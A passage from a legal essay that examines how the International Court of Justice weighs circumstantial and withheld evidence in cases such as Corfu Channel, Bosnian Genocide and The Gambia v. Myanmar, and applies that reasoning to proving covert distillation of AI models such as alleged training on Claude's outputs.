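The visit also let the experts check what Albanian officials told them. The officials said the soldiers at the monastery slept at night, but two armed soldiers stopped the group on its way up in the dark. At Denta Point, a headland that overlooks the whole strait, the experts found trenches and a newspaper from September 1948. These finds suggested that Albania had posted lookouts there in 1948. They didn't show whether it had done so in 1946, and the Court treated a lookout post there in that year as unproven.

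The experts concluded that the coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and they kept a normal watch with binoculars from Denta Point, the monastery and Cape Kiephali. The Court left out Denta Point and relied on the other two posts, which Albania admitted having. It adopted the experts' findings that lookouts at Cape Kiephali would have seen ships laying mines from north to south, and that lookouts at both posts would have seen ships laying them from south to north.

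The judgment does not discuss a southern approach, although the experts considered one in their written answers to the judges' questions. In that scenario, the ships came from the south, laid the mines from north to south and left the way they had come. The experts wrote that lookouts at Cape Kiephali would not have seen the operation, that those at the monastery might not have, and that only a post at Denta Point would certainly have noticed it. Yugoslav ships would probably have come from the north, but the Court could not exclude a southern approach on that ground because it had found that the minelayers were unknown.

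Because the chance of seeing the ships depended on the route, the weather and the lookouts' attention, the Court also needed the evidence of Albania's conduct. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the lookouts were alert, an 80 per cent chance that the weather was clear enough and a 90 per cent chance that the ships took a visible route. The chance that someone saw them would be about 65 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), which leaves considerable doubt. If a government that knew about the mines was ten times as likely to stay silent as one that did not, Albania's silence would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. If it was only one and a half times as likely, the probability would rise to about 73 per cent. Much of the disagreement among the judges was about how revealing that silence was.

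The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. It did not need to establish exactly when Albania had learned of the mines. Even if the minelayers had worked on the last night before the explosions, Albania would still have had time to warn the British ships, because the lookouts at the monastery reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania's counsel had accepted that it would be responsible if it had known in time.

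### The judges who disagreed

Britain had used largely the same facts to allege that Albania knew about the minelaying and had colluded in it. Badawi Pasha (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, argued that facts too weak to prove collusion could not prove the knowledge that would have followed from it. This is not quite right, because a state that colluded also knew, so knowledge is always at least as probable as collusion. If the judges saw a 60 per cent chance that Albania had colluded and a further 35 per cent chance that it had only seen the minelayers, collusion would remain unproven but knowledge would be 95 per cent likely. An accuser can therefore make its case easier to prove by alleging only what it needs. For example, it is easier to prove that a developer trained on Claude's answers than that it trained on them and its own staff collected them.

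Badawi Pasha made a stronger argument when he said that, once the Court had set collusion aside, it needed proof that someone on the coast had seen the ships. Nobody knew the date of the minelaying, so the weather at the time was also unknown. And Albania's lookouts may have been watching for Greek landings from small boats. Britain's counsel had conceded in his closing speech that the coastal authorities might have seen and heard nothing.

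Krylov criticised the night test because the experts knew that the vessel was coming and when it had left port. They first saw it at 670 metres, but the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery. The experts had partly answered the point about distance by saying that ships working from the south would have had to come much closer to the monastery to fix their position. Krylov also doubted that indirect evidence could ever make one state responsible to another, and wrote that "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". If the Court took that view today, an outside accuser could hardly ever prove distillation, because lineage tests and attribution from logs both rest on probabilities.

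Ecer (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ecer*, was more moderate. Albania had chosen him to sit on the case, as it was entitled to do because the bench had no Albanian judge. He accepted circumstantial evidence if it allowed only one rational conclusion, and offered innocent explanations for Albania's conduct. The majority had cited an order telling lookouts to report ships but take no action, which Ecer thought was meant to prevent another shooting like the one in May. He also suggested that Albania might have believed an international mine clearance board in London was responsible for warning ships. Judge Zoričić, a Yugoslav, added in a short declaration that Albania's government was new and inexperienced, so its diplomatic behaviour was poor evidence of what it knew.

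Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, but it is still hard to see why a government that had just discovered a minefield outside one of its ports would not ask who had laid it. The dissenters were more convincing about the weather and the lookouts. An accused developer would probably defend itself in the same way, with a separate innocent explanation for the accounts, the prompts and the lineage test. The court would then have to consider how likely it is that all of them are true.

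### The swept mines and hacked evidence

Britain had obtained the mines by sending minesweepers into Albanian waters, protected by an aircraft carrier and cruisers, against Albania's clearly expressed wishes. It argued that it had to secure the evidence before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove it. The Court rejected this defence because, in its view, a right to intervene to secure evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states and could pervert international justice. It also rejected Britain's plea of self-help, although it counted Albania's failure to act after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance. The judges held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. They did not find the October passage unlawful, even though Britain had refused to produce its naval orders.

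Yet the Court relied on the mines' type, position and condition to help establish what had damaged the ships and that the minefield was recent. The judgment does not discuss whether to exclude this evidence. Albania had asked only for a declaration that Britain's sweep was unlawful, and the Court granted it.

This suggests that if American agents hacked Alibaba and copied its training logs, the Court might condemn the intrusion and still consider the logs as evidence. But the precedent is weak, because the Court never ruled on whether unlawfully obtained evidence is admissible, and Albania's counsel had come to accept that the minefield was recent. Other tribunals have been stricter. In 2005, the arbitration tribunal hearing the Canadian company Methanex's claim against the United States refused to admit documents that Methanex had obtained by trespassing.

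Hacked files would also be easier to fake than a minefield. A French naval officer observed the sweep on 13 November, and the British navy took two of the mines to Malta for experts to examine. An intelligence service that copies a company's files works without neutral observers, so a court would want to check the files against something the hackers could not have invented. If the files included a checkpoint from late in training, an expert could rerun the training from that point and compare the result with the published weights.

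A declaration alone would do little to deter such hacking if a state could still win its case with the stolen files. Gathering evidence this way would also favour states with strong intelligence services, and the Court rejected Britain's defence for a similar reason. A state complaining about stolen weights would also have to explain why its own intrusion was acceptable.

### Lookout posts for a training run

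By the end of the case, nobody disputed that the minefield existed, and the Court only had to infer that Albania knew about it. In a distillation case, the accused will usually deny that the secret training happened. The reasoning in *Corfu Channel* therefore fits best once other evidence has shown that a company trained on another model's answers and the remaining question is whether its government knew. An accuser could also use it to prove the training, but the circumstantial evidence would then have to show that the training happened as well as who knew about it.

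The people at a company who choose, check and pay for training data are in the position of the lookouts. If a lineage test showed that a Qwen model had learned from Claude, and logs linked millions of Claude's answers to Alibaba's accounts, it would be hard to believe that nobody on the data team had noticed. The accuser would still have to show that this team handled the data for that model, just as Britain had to show that Albania had lookouts on that part of the coast.

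For the Chinese government, the nearest equivalent to Albania's lookout posts is a regulator. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data when regulators ask during an inspection. This power is easy to prove, but it does not show that any regulator used it. An inspection report on the model in question would be much better evidence. One person told Reuters that developers consulted the industry ministry about collecting foreign models' answers. If they did, a record of what they told the ministry would also be much better evidence.

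Silence after a complaint would be weaker evidence against China than it was against Albania. The mines endangered Albania's own port and, if Albania had not consented to them, violated its sovereignty, so an innocent government had good reason to investigate. Distilling an American model does China no such harm, and Chinese officials have defended the technique as standard, so a failure to investigate might only mean that they saw nothing wrong. If officials had told companies after the talks in Chengdu to delete their stored answers, that would be stronger evidence.

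A data centre resembles territory in that outsiders cannot freely inspect it, but several parties share control of it. The developer decides what runs on the servers it rents and may encrypt its files. The operator runs the building and the machines, and can see how much electricity and network capacity the developer uses. The state where the data centre is located can order a search.

If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, the text would take up roughly 600 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The operator of a large data centre would have no reason to notice a file of that size. It would notice a training run on thousands of chips, but could not tell from outside whether the run used Claude's answers. A court could therefore infer from the operator's control of the data centre that it knew about the training run, but not that it knew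 where the data came from. The court could infer much more from the developer's control over its own files.

Private ownership adds another step to the proof. Albania's lookouts were soldiers, so what they saw counted as the state's knowledge. Because Alibaba's engineers are not state officials, even overwhelming evidence that they knew about the derivation would have to be combined with evidence of a report, meeting or inspection that informed the government.

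The inference would be weaker still if the training took place outside China. The host country's police, unlike China's, can search the foreign data centres that Moonshot uses. The Court relaxed its approach to evidence because the injured state often cannot get direct proof. If a friendly government could have obtained the operator's records, a court could fairly ask whether the United States had requested them before relying on inference.

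Published weights cause a different problem, because anyone can download a model, alter it and publish the result under a similar name. If a test finds traces of OpenAI's o1 in a modified Qwen model, whoever modified it may have added them, as researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did. The tester should therefore use files that the accused developer released and record their hashes. If the original model's weights are also public, having a copy is not evidence of theft, and the government of the country where a derivative appears has no more reason than any other to know who made it.

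## How certain a court must be: the Bosnian Genocide case and after

In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt, but it did not say whether every claim between states has to meet that test. The Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, sets no standard of proof. Article 53 comes closest by requiring the Court to satisfy itself that a claim is "well founded in fact and law" when the other side does not take part. The standard therefore has to come from the Court's judgments, and the fullest statement of it is in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide case.

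### Two levels of certainty

Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice over killings by Bosnian Serb forces in the 1992 to 1995 war. Bosnia wanted the Court to decide on a balance of probabilities because it was alleging a treaty breach. Serbia answered that such a serious charge required proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a state's responsibilities under the Genocide Convention are "not of a criminal nature". The Court still chose a standard close to the one Serbia wanted.

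In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that the judges must be fully convinced. It applied this standard both to whether acts of genocide had been committed and to whether they were attributable to Serbia. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It did not explain how much the two standards differ.

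The Court found overwhelming evidence of mass killings in towns and detention camps across Bosnia. But genocide also requires an intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part, and the Court found that intent proven only at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims there in July 1995, as Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) recount in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*.

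Serbia had financed the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. The Court nevertheless found, by thirteen votes to two, that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Belgrade ordered the killings or had effective control of the operation. To establish complicity, Bosnia had to prove that Serbia gave its aid while knowing what the killers intended. The killers had decided on the massacre only shortly before they began it, and Bosnia could not prove that Belgrade learned of the decision in time. The Court wrote that such knowledge was not established "beyond any doubt", which read literally is stricter than "fully conclusive" and almost impossible to meet. Four judges voted against the finding on complicity.

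The court found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Bosnia had to show only that Serbia knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger of genocide and did not use its influence to stop it. Foreign governments had voiced fears about Srebrenica, and Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, had close ties to the Bosnian Serb leaders. The lower standard of proof probably helped Bosnia less than the change in what it had to prove, since showing that officials knew of a danger is much easier than showing that they knew of a plan.

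Bosnia received no financial compensation for this breach because it could not show with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had acted. A state that complained of China's failure to stop a distillation campaign could face the same difficulty, because a warning from the industry ministry might have ended the campaign or might only have led the developer to hide it better.

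The Court's vice-president disagreed with the majority's method as well as its result. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, he saw "massive and compelling evidence" that Serbia had taken part in the genocide, as a principal or an accomplice. He thought the majority should have inferred genocidal intent from the consistent pattern of crimes across Bosnia, as the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had been willing to do. He would also have drawn inferences from Serbia's failure to supply unedited documents of its Supreme Defence Council.

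### Which sources the Court trusted

Much of the difference between the Court's findings on Srebrenica and on the rest of Bosnia came from the quality of the evidence. The Yugoslavia tribunal had held full trials over Srebrenica, in which defence lawyers questioned the witnesses and the judges applied the criminal standard of proof. The Court treated the tribunal's findings of fact at trial as highly persuasive unless an appeal had overturned them, and gave due weight to its conclusions about intent. It gave no weight to the prosecutor's genocide charges, because an indictment is only one side's allegation. It also discounted the tribunal's rulings from earlier stages, which were made on a lower standard.

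For other material, the Court asked whether the source was neutral, how it had produced the evidence, and whether the evidence contained admissions or undisputed facts. A report by the UN Secretary-General on the fall of Srebrenica met these criteria well because its authors were independent and had used many sources.

The American evidence against Chinese developers would carry less weight. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI comes from the accusing government, which has not published the records behind it. An Entity List designation would resemble an indictment, since the standard for listing is only "reasonable cause to believe". If an outside expert could check Anthropic's raw logs, they would deserve more weight than its reports about them, because its systems recorded the requests before there was a case. The Alibaba paper on training with GPT-4 outputs would also carry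 weight as an admission, but only for the models it describes.

A judgment by an American court could be more useful if Alibaba had defended itself at trial. It would still come from the accuser's own courts, which would probably have applied the balance of probabilities. An international court that wanted greater certainty would have to examine the evidence again, and there is no neutral tribunal for AI disputes whose findings it could adopt.

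### The only reasonable inference

In the Bosnia judgment, the Court also held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. Taken literally, this test would let even a far-fetched alternative explanation defeat the claim. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court explained that intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the conduct. Verfassungsblog (2026), a German legal publication, traces the test to *Corfu Channel* and notes that its application is still uncertain.

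Croatia had sued over crimes by the Yugoslav army and Serb forces, most of them in 1991, and Serbia had counterclaimed over a Croatian offensive against the Serbs of the Krajina region in 1995. The Court found that both sides had killed members of the other group in ways that could count as acts of genocide, but it did not find genocidal intent on either side. In its view, Serb forces had mainly wanted to drive Croats out of the territory they claimed. The Court noted that Croatia's own figure of 12,500 dead was small relative to the part of the Croat population that Croatia said Serb forces had targeted.

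The Court rejected Croatia's claim by fifteen votes to two, and Serbia's unanimously. Judge Cançado Trindade dissented on Croatia's claim, arguing that the Court had set the threshold too high and that human rights courts drew inferences more readily when a state had committed grave and systematic abuses. His objection has some force. A government that wants to destroy a group will often want its land too, so if courts always accept expulsion as a reasonable alternative explanation, almost no pattern of conduct can prove genocide without written orders or confessions.

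### Myanmar and the evidence taken together

The International Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 19 November 2026. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, reports The Gambia's argument that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the scale, nature and gravity of the army's attacks on the Rohingya and their focus on one group. Myanmar's lawyers argued at the January hearings that the standard was effectively the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Between the hearings and the judgment, Adnan predicted difficulty in *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ* because no international criminal court had yet convicted anyone of the genocide. He thought the two tests were designed to make findings of genocide rare.

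The Court kept both tests and still found genocide, by nine votes to six. The law firm Akin explains in *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) that the majority weighed the killings together with surrounding facts rather than looking for a uniform pattern of conduct. These facts included discrimination, hate speech sponsored by the military, sexual violence, attacks on children and the resettlement of Rohingya land. Some of them are not acts of genocide in themselves, but the majority used them to judge the purpose of the killings.

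Myanmar offered counter-insurgency, forced displacement and collective punishment as other explanations, but the judges held that none reasonably accounted for all the evidence. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* reports, for example, that soldiers had attacked people already fleeing to Bangladesh and that the violence went well beyond what punishment would have required. The Court added that an army can fight insurgents and also intend to destroy a group, so proof of a military aim does not by itself defeat the claim.

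The six dissenters on this point thought the majority had not excluded the alternatives and had weakened the standard by adding up contextual evidence. The soundness of adding up evidence depends on how independent the facts are. Suppose each of four facts is twice as likely if the army intended to destroy the group as it is if the army only wanted to expel it. If the facts are independent, together they are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as likely. If all four follow from a single earlier policy of discrimination, together they may be only about twice as likely. The same caution applies to evidence of distillation, because shared network addresses, payment methods and timing might all come from one reseller.

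Most of the evidence before the Court was written. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. A separate UN fact-finding mission had used a lower standard of proof than the Court's, but Aceris Law reports that the judges considered its factual reports generally reliable because of its methods and the other evidence supporting the reports. They gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions. An international court could likewise use a laboratory's finding that a Qwen model resembles Claude without adopting the laboratory's view that this was theft.

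The standard was demanding enough that some of The Gambia's claims failed. The Court did not find that Myanmar had imposed living conditions intended to destroy the Rohingya, or that it had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

A spokeswoman for Myanmar's president called the judgment unfair because the judges were not unanimous, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). The split does not affect the judgment's validity, since the Court decides by majority and each judge applies the standard to the evidence separately. But it shows that "fully conclusive" is not precise enough to make experienced judges agree. An accuser can win with nine votes even if the other six judges have serious doubts.

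### Cases without a stated standard

In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court did not say how certain it had to be. During the war between Iran and Iraq, American forces twice destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, first after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and then after a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. Iran sued, and the United States argued self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had carried out the missile and mine attacks.

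There was no direct evidence of what type of missile had hit the tanker. The evidence about the mine was better, because the US Navy had found other moored mines in the same area with serial numbers that matched mines on an Iranian ship it had captured. But Iraq was laying mines in the Gulf too, and the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It held that the United States had not proved an armed attack by Iran in either case.

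The serial numbers resemble a lineage test because they showed where the neighbouring mines came from but did not prove that the mine that exploded had the same origin. Similarly, if a tester finds traces of Claude in a model on Alibaba's website but the American complaint concerns a different version of that model, the finding may not prove that the version in the complaint was derived from Claude.

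Judge Higgins complained in her separate opinion that the Court had not told the parties what standard it was applying. She thought states could learn little from its judgments beyond the principle that a graver charge needs more convincing evidence. Judge Buergenthal asked where the Court had found its test of "insufficient" evidence. Their criticism is fair, because the United States could not know how far its evidence had fallen short or whether a second serial number would have helped.

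Two years later, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Court decided the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claims over Uganda's invasion. It described how it would weigh evidence but again set no general standard. According to Akin, it was cautious with material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular weight to statements against the speaker's own interest. Some of the most useful evidence came from a judicial commission that Uganda itself had set up, which had questioned people directly involved.

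The Court found "credible and persuasive" evidence that Ugandan officers and soldiers, including senior ones, had looted Congolese resources. It did not find that the looting was government policy, but it still held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct. It also held Uganda responsible for failing to stop looting by private persons in Ituri, which Uganda occupied. An accuser who cannot prove a government programme may therefore still win on a narrower claim. But China does not employ Alibaba's engineers as Uganda employed its soldiers, so the accuser would need a rule that obliges governments to supervise developers.

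The *Armed Activities* judgment also makes it hard to predict the standard from the gravity of the charge alone. Invading a neighbour and occupying part of it is among the most serious things a state can do, but the Court did not require fully conclusive evidence. When it set compensation in 2022, it said that proof of damage allowed more flexibility than proof of responsibility, and it awarded 325 million dollars even though many of the records were incomplete.

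### Which standard would fit covert model derivation

The answer would depend on which rule the accused state had allegedly broken. Each claim in the table assumes that a treaty creates such a rule.

| Claim | What the accuser has to prove | Standard that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a commercial rule | A company trained on the original without permission, and its state answers for this under the treaty | More probable than not |
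| Breach of a security treaty | The same, for a model that the treaty protects because it is dangerous | A high level of certainty |
| A deliberate state programme | Officials ordered or directed the copying | Close to "fully conclusive" |
| Failure to investigate | The state had reasonable grounds for suspicion and did not investigate properly | Reasonable suspicion for the duty to arise; a high level of certainty for the failure |

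Judge Greenwood's separate opinion in *Pulp Mills* is a good guide to the standard of proof for commercial disputes. He would have reserved the higher standard for charges like those in the Bosnian case and decided the river dispute on a balance of probabilities. This was partly because the higher standard would make environmental harm almost impossible to prove. Distillation is at least as hard to prove from outside, and the likely remedy is money or a licence fee. A wrong finding would hurt the accused company, but the finding could be reversed or the money repaid.

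Suppose a security treaty forbids copying models that can plan serious cyberattacks. An accusation of breaching it is graver than a commercial one, so under the Court's approach the accuser needs stronger evidence. But missing a breach also does more harm, so the rule makes it hardest to prove the breaches that other states most need to know about.

There is still a reason to require stronger proof for graver charges, since a mistaken finding that a state broke a security treaty may lead to sanctions or retaliation that the accused could not easily undo. A second common argument, that grave wrongs are rarer and therefore need more proof, is weaker. In *Re B*, a 2008 child protection case, the British House of Lords rejected any automatic link between seriousness and improbability. It kept "more probable than not" as the standard for all civil cases and let judges consider how likely the event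 was on the facts. Distillation is common in the AI industry, so an accusation of it can be serious without being improbable.

Other tribunals have used a standard between the two extremes. The commission that decided claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia required "clear and convincing" evidence of serious violations. It did not require more when the conduct was potentially criminal, because it was deciding on the responsibility of states. A similar standard would suit a security treaty because it would protect the accused from a finding based on one doubtful test without requiring the accuser to exclude every doubt.

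A charge that Beijing ran the copying as a programme would resemble the charge of collusion in *Corfu Channel*, and an accused state would certainly ask for fully conclusive proof. The public evidence would fail under any of these standards. The American agencies claimed only that Beijing was likely aware of the copying, and Alibaba had its own commercial reasons to train on a rival's answers. Under the reasoning in the Myanmar case, a commercial motive would not rule out state direction, because the two can coexist. But the accuser would still have to show that state direction was the only reasonable inference, and the companies' commercial interest alone can explain the known facts.

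An accuser would do better to bring the narrower claims alongside the grave one, as Bosnia and The Gambia did. The duty to investigate in the Myanmar case is especially useful. According to Akin, it arises once there are reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act, and the investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. Under a similar AI rule, China could have to investigate on the basis of the logs and one reasonably reliable lineage test, even if they would not prove that a model was trained on the answers. A claim for failure to prevent would help less, because the accuser would still have to prove the copying took place.

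The standard also affects the defence. An article in *Proving Genocide*, a Just Security series on the Myanmar case, argues that the Court should normally judge an inference against the explanations the parties have offered, since otherwise the losing side has no chance to contest the explanation the judges prefer. Another article in the series explains that a respondent has no duty to disprove intent, but takes a greater risk if it leaves the evidence unexplained. If China denied that Alibaba had ever used the accounts, it could hardly ask the judges to assume that Alibaba had used them only to evaluate its models.

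### Probabilities as legal standards

Lineage tests produce numbers, but the International Court of Justice has never attached numbers to the phrases it uses for the standard of proof. In a 1982 survey of American federal judges by the legal scholar McCauliff, the average answers were about 90 per cent for "beyond a reasonable doubt", 75 per cent for "clear and convincing" and 55 per cent for a balance of probabilities.

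Decision theory gives a way to choose the threshold. Let F be the harm from wrongly condemning an innocent state and M the harm from missing a real breach. If p is the probability that the accusation is true, a finding against the accused does less expected harm than a finding in its favour when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrongful finding is three times as harmful, it is 75 per cent, and if it is ten times as harmful, about 91 per cent. A charge that could trigger sanctions increases F, which raises the threshold, while a dangerous model increases M, which lowers it. The Court's rule that graver charges need more certainty reflects only the first effect.

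Stating probabilities as numbers also makes some mistakes easier to notice. A court might reject five innocent explanations for a match because each has only a 4 per cent chance of being true. If no two can be true together, there is still a 20 per cent chance that one of them is, so the accusation is at most 80 per cent likely. A judge who considered the explanations one at a time could miss this and call guilt the only reasonable inference. Small doubts about the five facts in a distillation claim can also add up unnoticed.

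A high probability is not always enough for a fair finding. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely to have got in without paying, yet few people would let the organiser win a case against him on that basis alone. Similarly, if nine out of ten developers in a city had trained on Claude's answers, that would not justify sanctions against a developer about whom nothing else was known. The accuser should have evidence about the particular company, such as its accounts or its model.

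A probability also does not show how thoroughly anyone has investigated the charge. Two judges may both think a charge 80 per cent likely, one after reading a press report and the other after experts have examined the training data. The first should want more evidence before deciding, especially if it is easy to obtain. Such figures are also often guesses, so a court that wrote "83 per cent" in its judgment would appear to know more than it did.

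Probabilities are therefore best used to check the judges' reasoning, with the legal standard left in words. The expert would report a likelihood ratio and its uncertainty, and the judges would supply their own view of the other evidence. Suppose the ratio is 50. A judge who thought the accusation 10 per cent likely before the test should now think it about 85 per cent likely, and a colleague who began at 50 per cent should now be at about 98 per cent. Both would find against the accused on a balance of probabilities. If the standard required 95 per cent certainty, only the second would, although both agreed about the test. The parties could then see that their real dispute was over the other evidence, in this case the logs.

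## When a party refuses to hand over evidence

The International Court of Justice can ask a state for evidence but cannot force the state to hand it over. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the Court may call on either party to produce a document or explain a point, even before the hearings begin, and it takes formal note of any refusal. The article attaches no consequence to a refusal, so the judges decide how much weight to give it. Under Article 50, the Court may ask any person or organisation to carry out an inquiry or give an expert opinion, but experts still need permission to enter a country or examine files. The naval officers in *Corfu Channel* could inspect the coasts at Šibenik and Saranda only because Yugoslavia and Albania let them in.

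A state can also refuse to take part at all. Article 53 then lets the other party ask for a decision in its favour, but the Court must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania stayed away when the Court assessed compensation for the two British destroyers. In an order of 19 November 1949, the Court relied on Articles 50 and 53 and had experts check Britain's figures. The experts valued the *Saumarez* slightly higher than Britain had, but the Court awarded only the amount Britain had claimed for the ship.

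That check was possible because Britain had the ships and the bills. If China stayed away from a distillation case, experts could examine the American logs and any published weights, but the training data would remain in China. Both governments have boycotted proceedings before. The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it in 1985, and China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea. The tribunal appointed its own experts and ruled against China on most points in 2016, but that dispute concerned reefs that are visible in satellite images, unlike the contents of a training dataset.

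### Britain's naval orders

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania claimed that the British warships had violated its sovereignty on the day they struck the mines. This claim depended on whether their passage was "innocent", meaning that it did not threaten the coastal state. The commander of the *Volage* had written in his report that the crew made the most of the chance to study Albanian defences, and he referred to a document called XCU, which contained the admiral's orders for the voyage. The International Court of Justice asked Britain for XCU under Article 49. Britain's representative refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

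The Court said it could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from what the events suggested. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and none fired even after two had hit mines. Britain's representative said the orders dealt only with what to do if Albania opened fire. The Court accepted that Britain wanted to test Albania's attitude and make a show of force, but held that the passage was lawful. It also found no basis for concluding that the ships had orders to reconnoitre the coast.

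Britain later released the orders to its National Archives. Carty (2004), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, reproduces them and traces the argument inside the government over whether to disclose them. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney General, thought they showed a naval operation deliberately aimed at "trailing our coats", or inviting a fight, and partly meant to observe what other defences Albania had. The orders forbade the ships to shoot first, but the navy had already chosen targets on land and arranged for aircraft to help direct the fire. Sir Eric Beckett, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, warned that the documents might suggest that the voyage was mainly meant to see whether Albania would fire again and to bombard it if it did, and he added that "the impression which these documents give is the truth."

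Shawcross and Beckett at first wanted to hand over the orders, partly because a refusal would make it obvious that Britain was hiding something. The Foreign Secretary agreed. After further consultation, Shawcross concluded that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages and wrote of the "disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence". The Admiralty argued that the Court should be left to judge Britain's intentions from what the ships did, and the Prime Minister agreed. Carty concludes that the government was worried about losing the case, not about security. Officials had discussed whether they could disclose the orders with the sensitive passages removed.

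The orders might not have changed the result, since the Court thought a passage meant to test Albania could still be innocent. But if Shawcross read them correctly, the judges were wrong about the reconnaissance and had no way to find out. They could have asked for an edited copy or a more detailed explanation of why the whole document had to stay secret. By the time historians could read the orders, it was too late to reopen the case, because the Statute allows a party to seek revision of a judgment only within ten years.

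The same judges had drawn strong conclusions from Albania's failure to protest or investigate, but that failure fitted other evidence that Albania had watched the strait closely. Britain's refusal to hand over evidence pointed to a hostile plan, which conflicted with the restraint suggested by the ships' conduct. Albania also had the burden of proving that the passage was unlawful.

### Serbia's Supreme Defence Council minutes

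The problem was more serious in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Yugoslavia's political leaders made decisions about the army in the Supreme Defence Council, whose minutes could have shown how far Belgrade directed the Bosnian Serb forces. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal ordered Belgrade to hand over records of the council's meetings for the trial of Slobodan Milošević. Belgrade did so under an arrangement that kept most of them sealed on national security grounds, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007). A Serbian official had told the institute about two years earlier that one major concern was the effect the minutes might have on Bosnia's case at the International Court of Justice.

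Bosnia had only the edited version, so it twice asked the Court to obtain the full text. The Court declined both times. Al-Khasawneh's dissent quotes its explanation that Bosnia already had extensive documentation, especially from the tribunal's accessible records. The Court added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions, but it drew none from the missing passages.

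The International Court of Justice had a poor reason for not asking for Serbia's full minutes, which was that many other documents were available. Bosnia had little proof of what Belgrade had ordered and known, and the minutes were an obvious place to look for it. In 1948, the Court had refused to accept a copy of an extract from a document unless the party filed the complete original. It was much less strict with Serbia's minutes, although the missing parts could have mattered far more.

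Al-Khasawneh argued that Serbia's refusal should have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia, or at least allowed the Court to rely more freely on inference, as it had in *Corfu Channel*. He pointed out that Article 49 requires the Court to take formal note of a refusal, not of the other side's suggestion. The majority could have answered that Serbia never refused a request from the Court, because the Court never made one. But that answer only strengthens his main complaint that the judges should have asked, because a state does not have to explain why it is keeping evidence secret if the court never asks for it.

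Parts of the minutes did become public. IWPR reported that those already available in 2007 suggested Belgrade was still paying Bosnian Serb officers in 1998. A former Yugoslav president had testified that the council decided in 1993 to formalise its support for those officers by creating a special personnel centre in the Yugoslav army. In 2011, the Yugoslavia tribunal quoted the minutes openly in its trial judgment against Momčilo Perišić, the army's former chief of staff, largely as evidence of the money, equipment and personnel that Belgrade supplied. None of the passages it quoted was an order for the killings at Srebrenica. The tribunal convicted Perišić of aiding crimes in Bosnia, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2013.

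These disclosures give reason for caution about how much the full minutes would have helped Bosnia. They added detail about Serbian support, which the International Court of Justice had largely accepted anyway, but support was not enough to prove that Serbia controlled the massacre or knew of the plan in time. The judges in Milošević's trial had seen the sealed records and ruled in 2004 that there was enough evidence of genocide in seven municipalities for the trial to continue, but the ruling does not show how much they relied on the minutes. An adverse inference that the minutes contained an order for the Srebrenica killings would therefore have been risky. It would have been safer to infer that they showed closer military ties than Serbia admitted.

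### Where judges infer more readily

The WTO's Appellate Body took a firmer approach to withheld evidence in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil alleged that Canada's government export bank had illegally subsidised an airline's purchase of Canadian aircraft. To prove a subsidy, Brazil had to show that the airline borrowed on better terms than the market offered. Brazil had some of the airline's financial filings but not the loan contract. The panel hearing the dispute asked Canada for the loan terms, and Canada refused.

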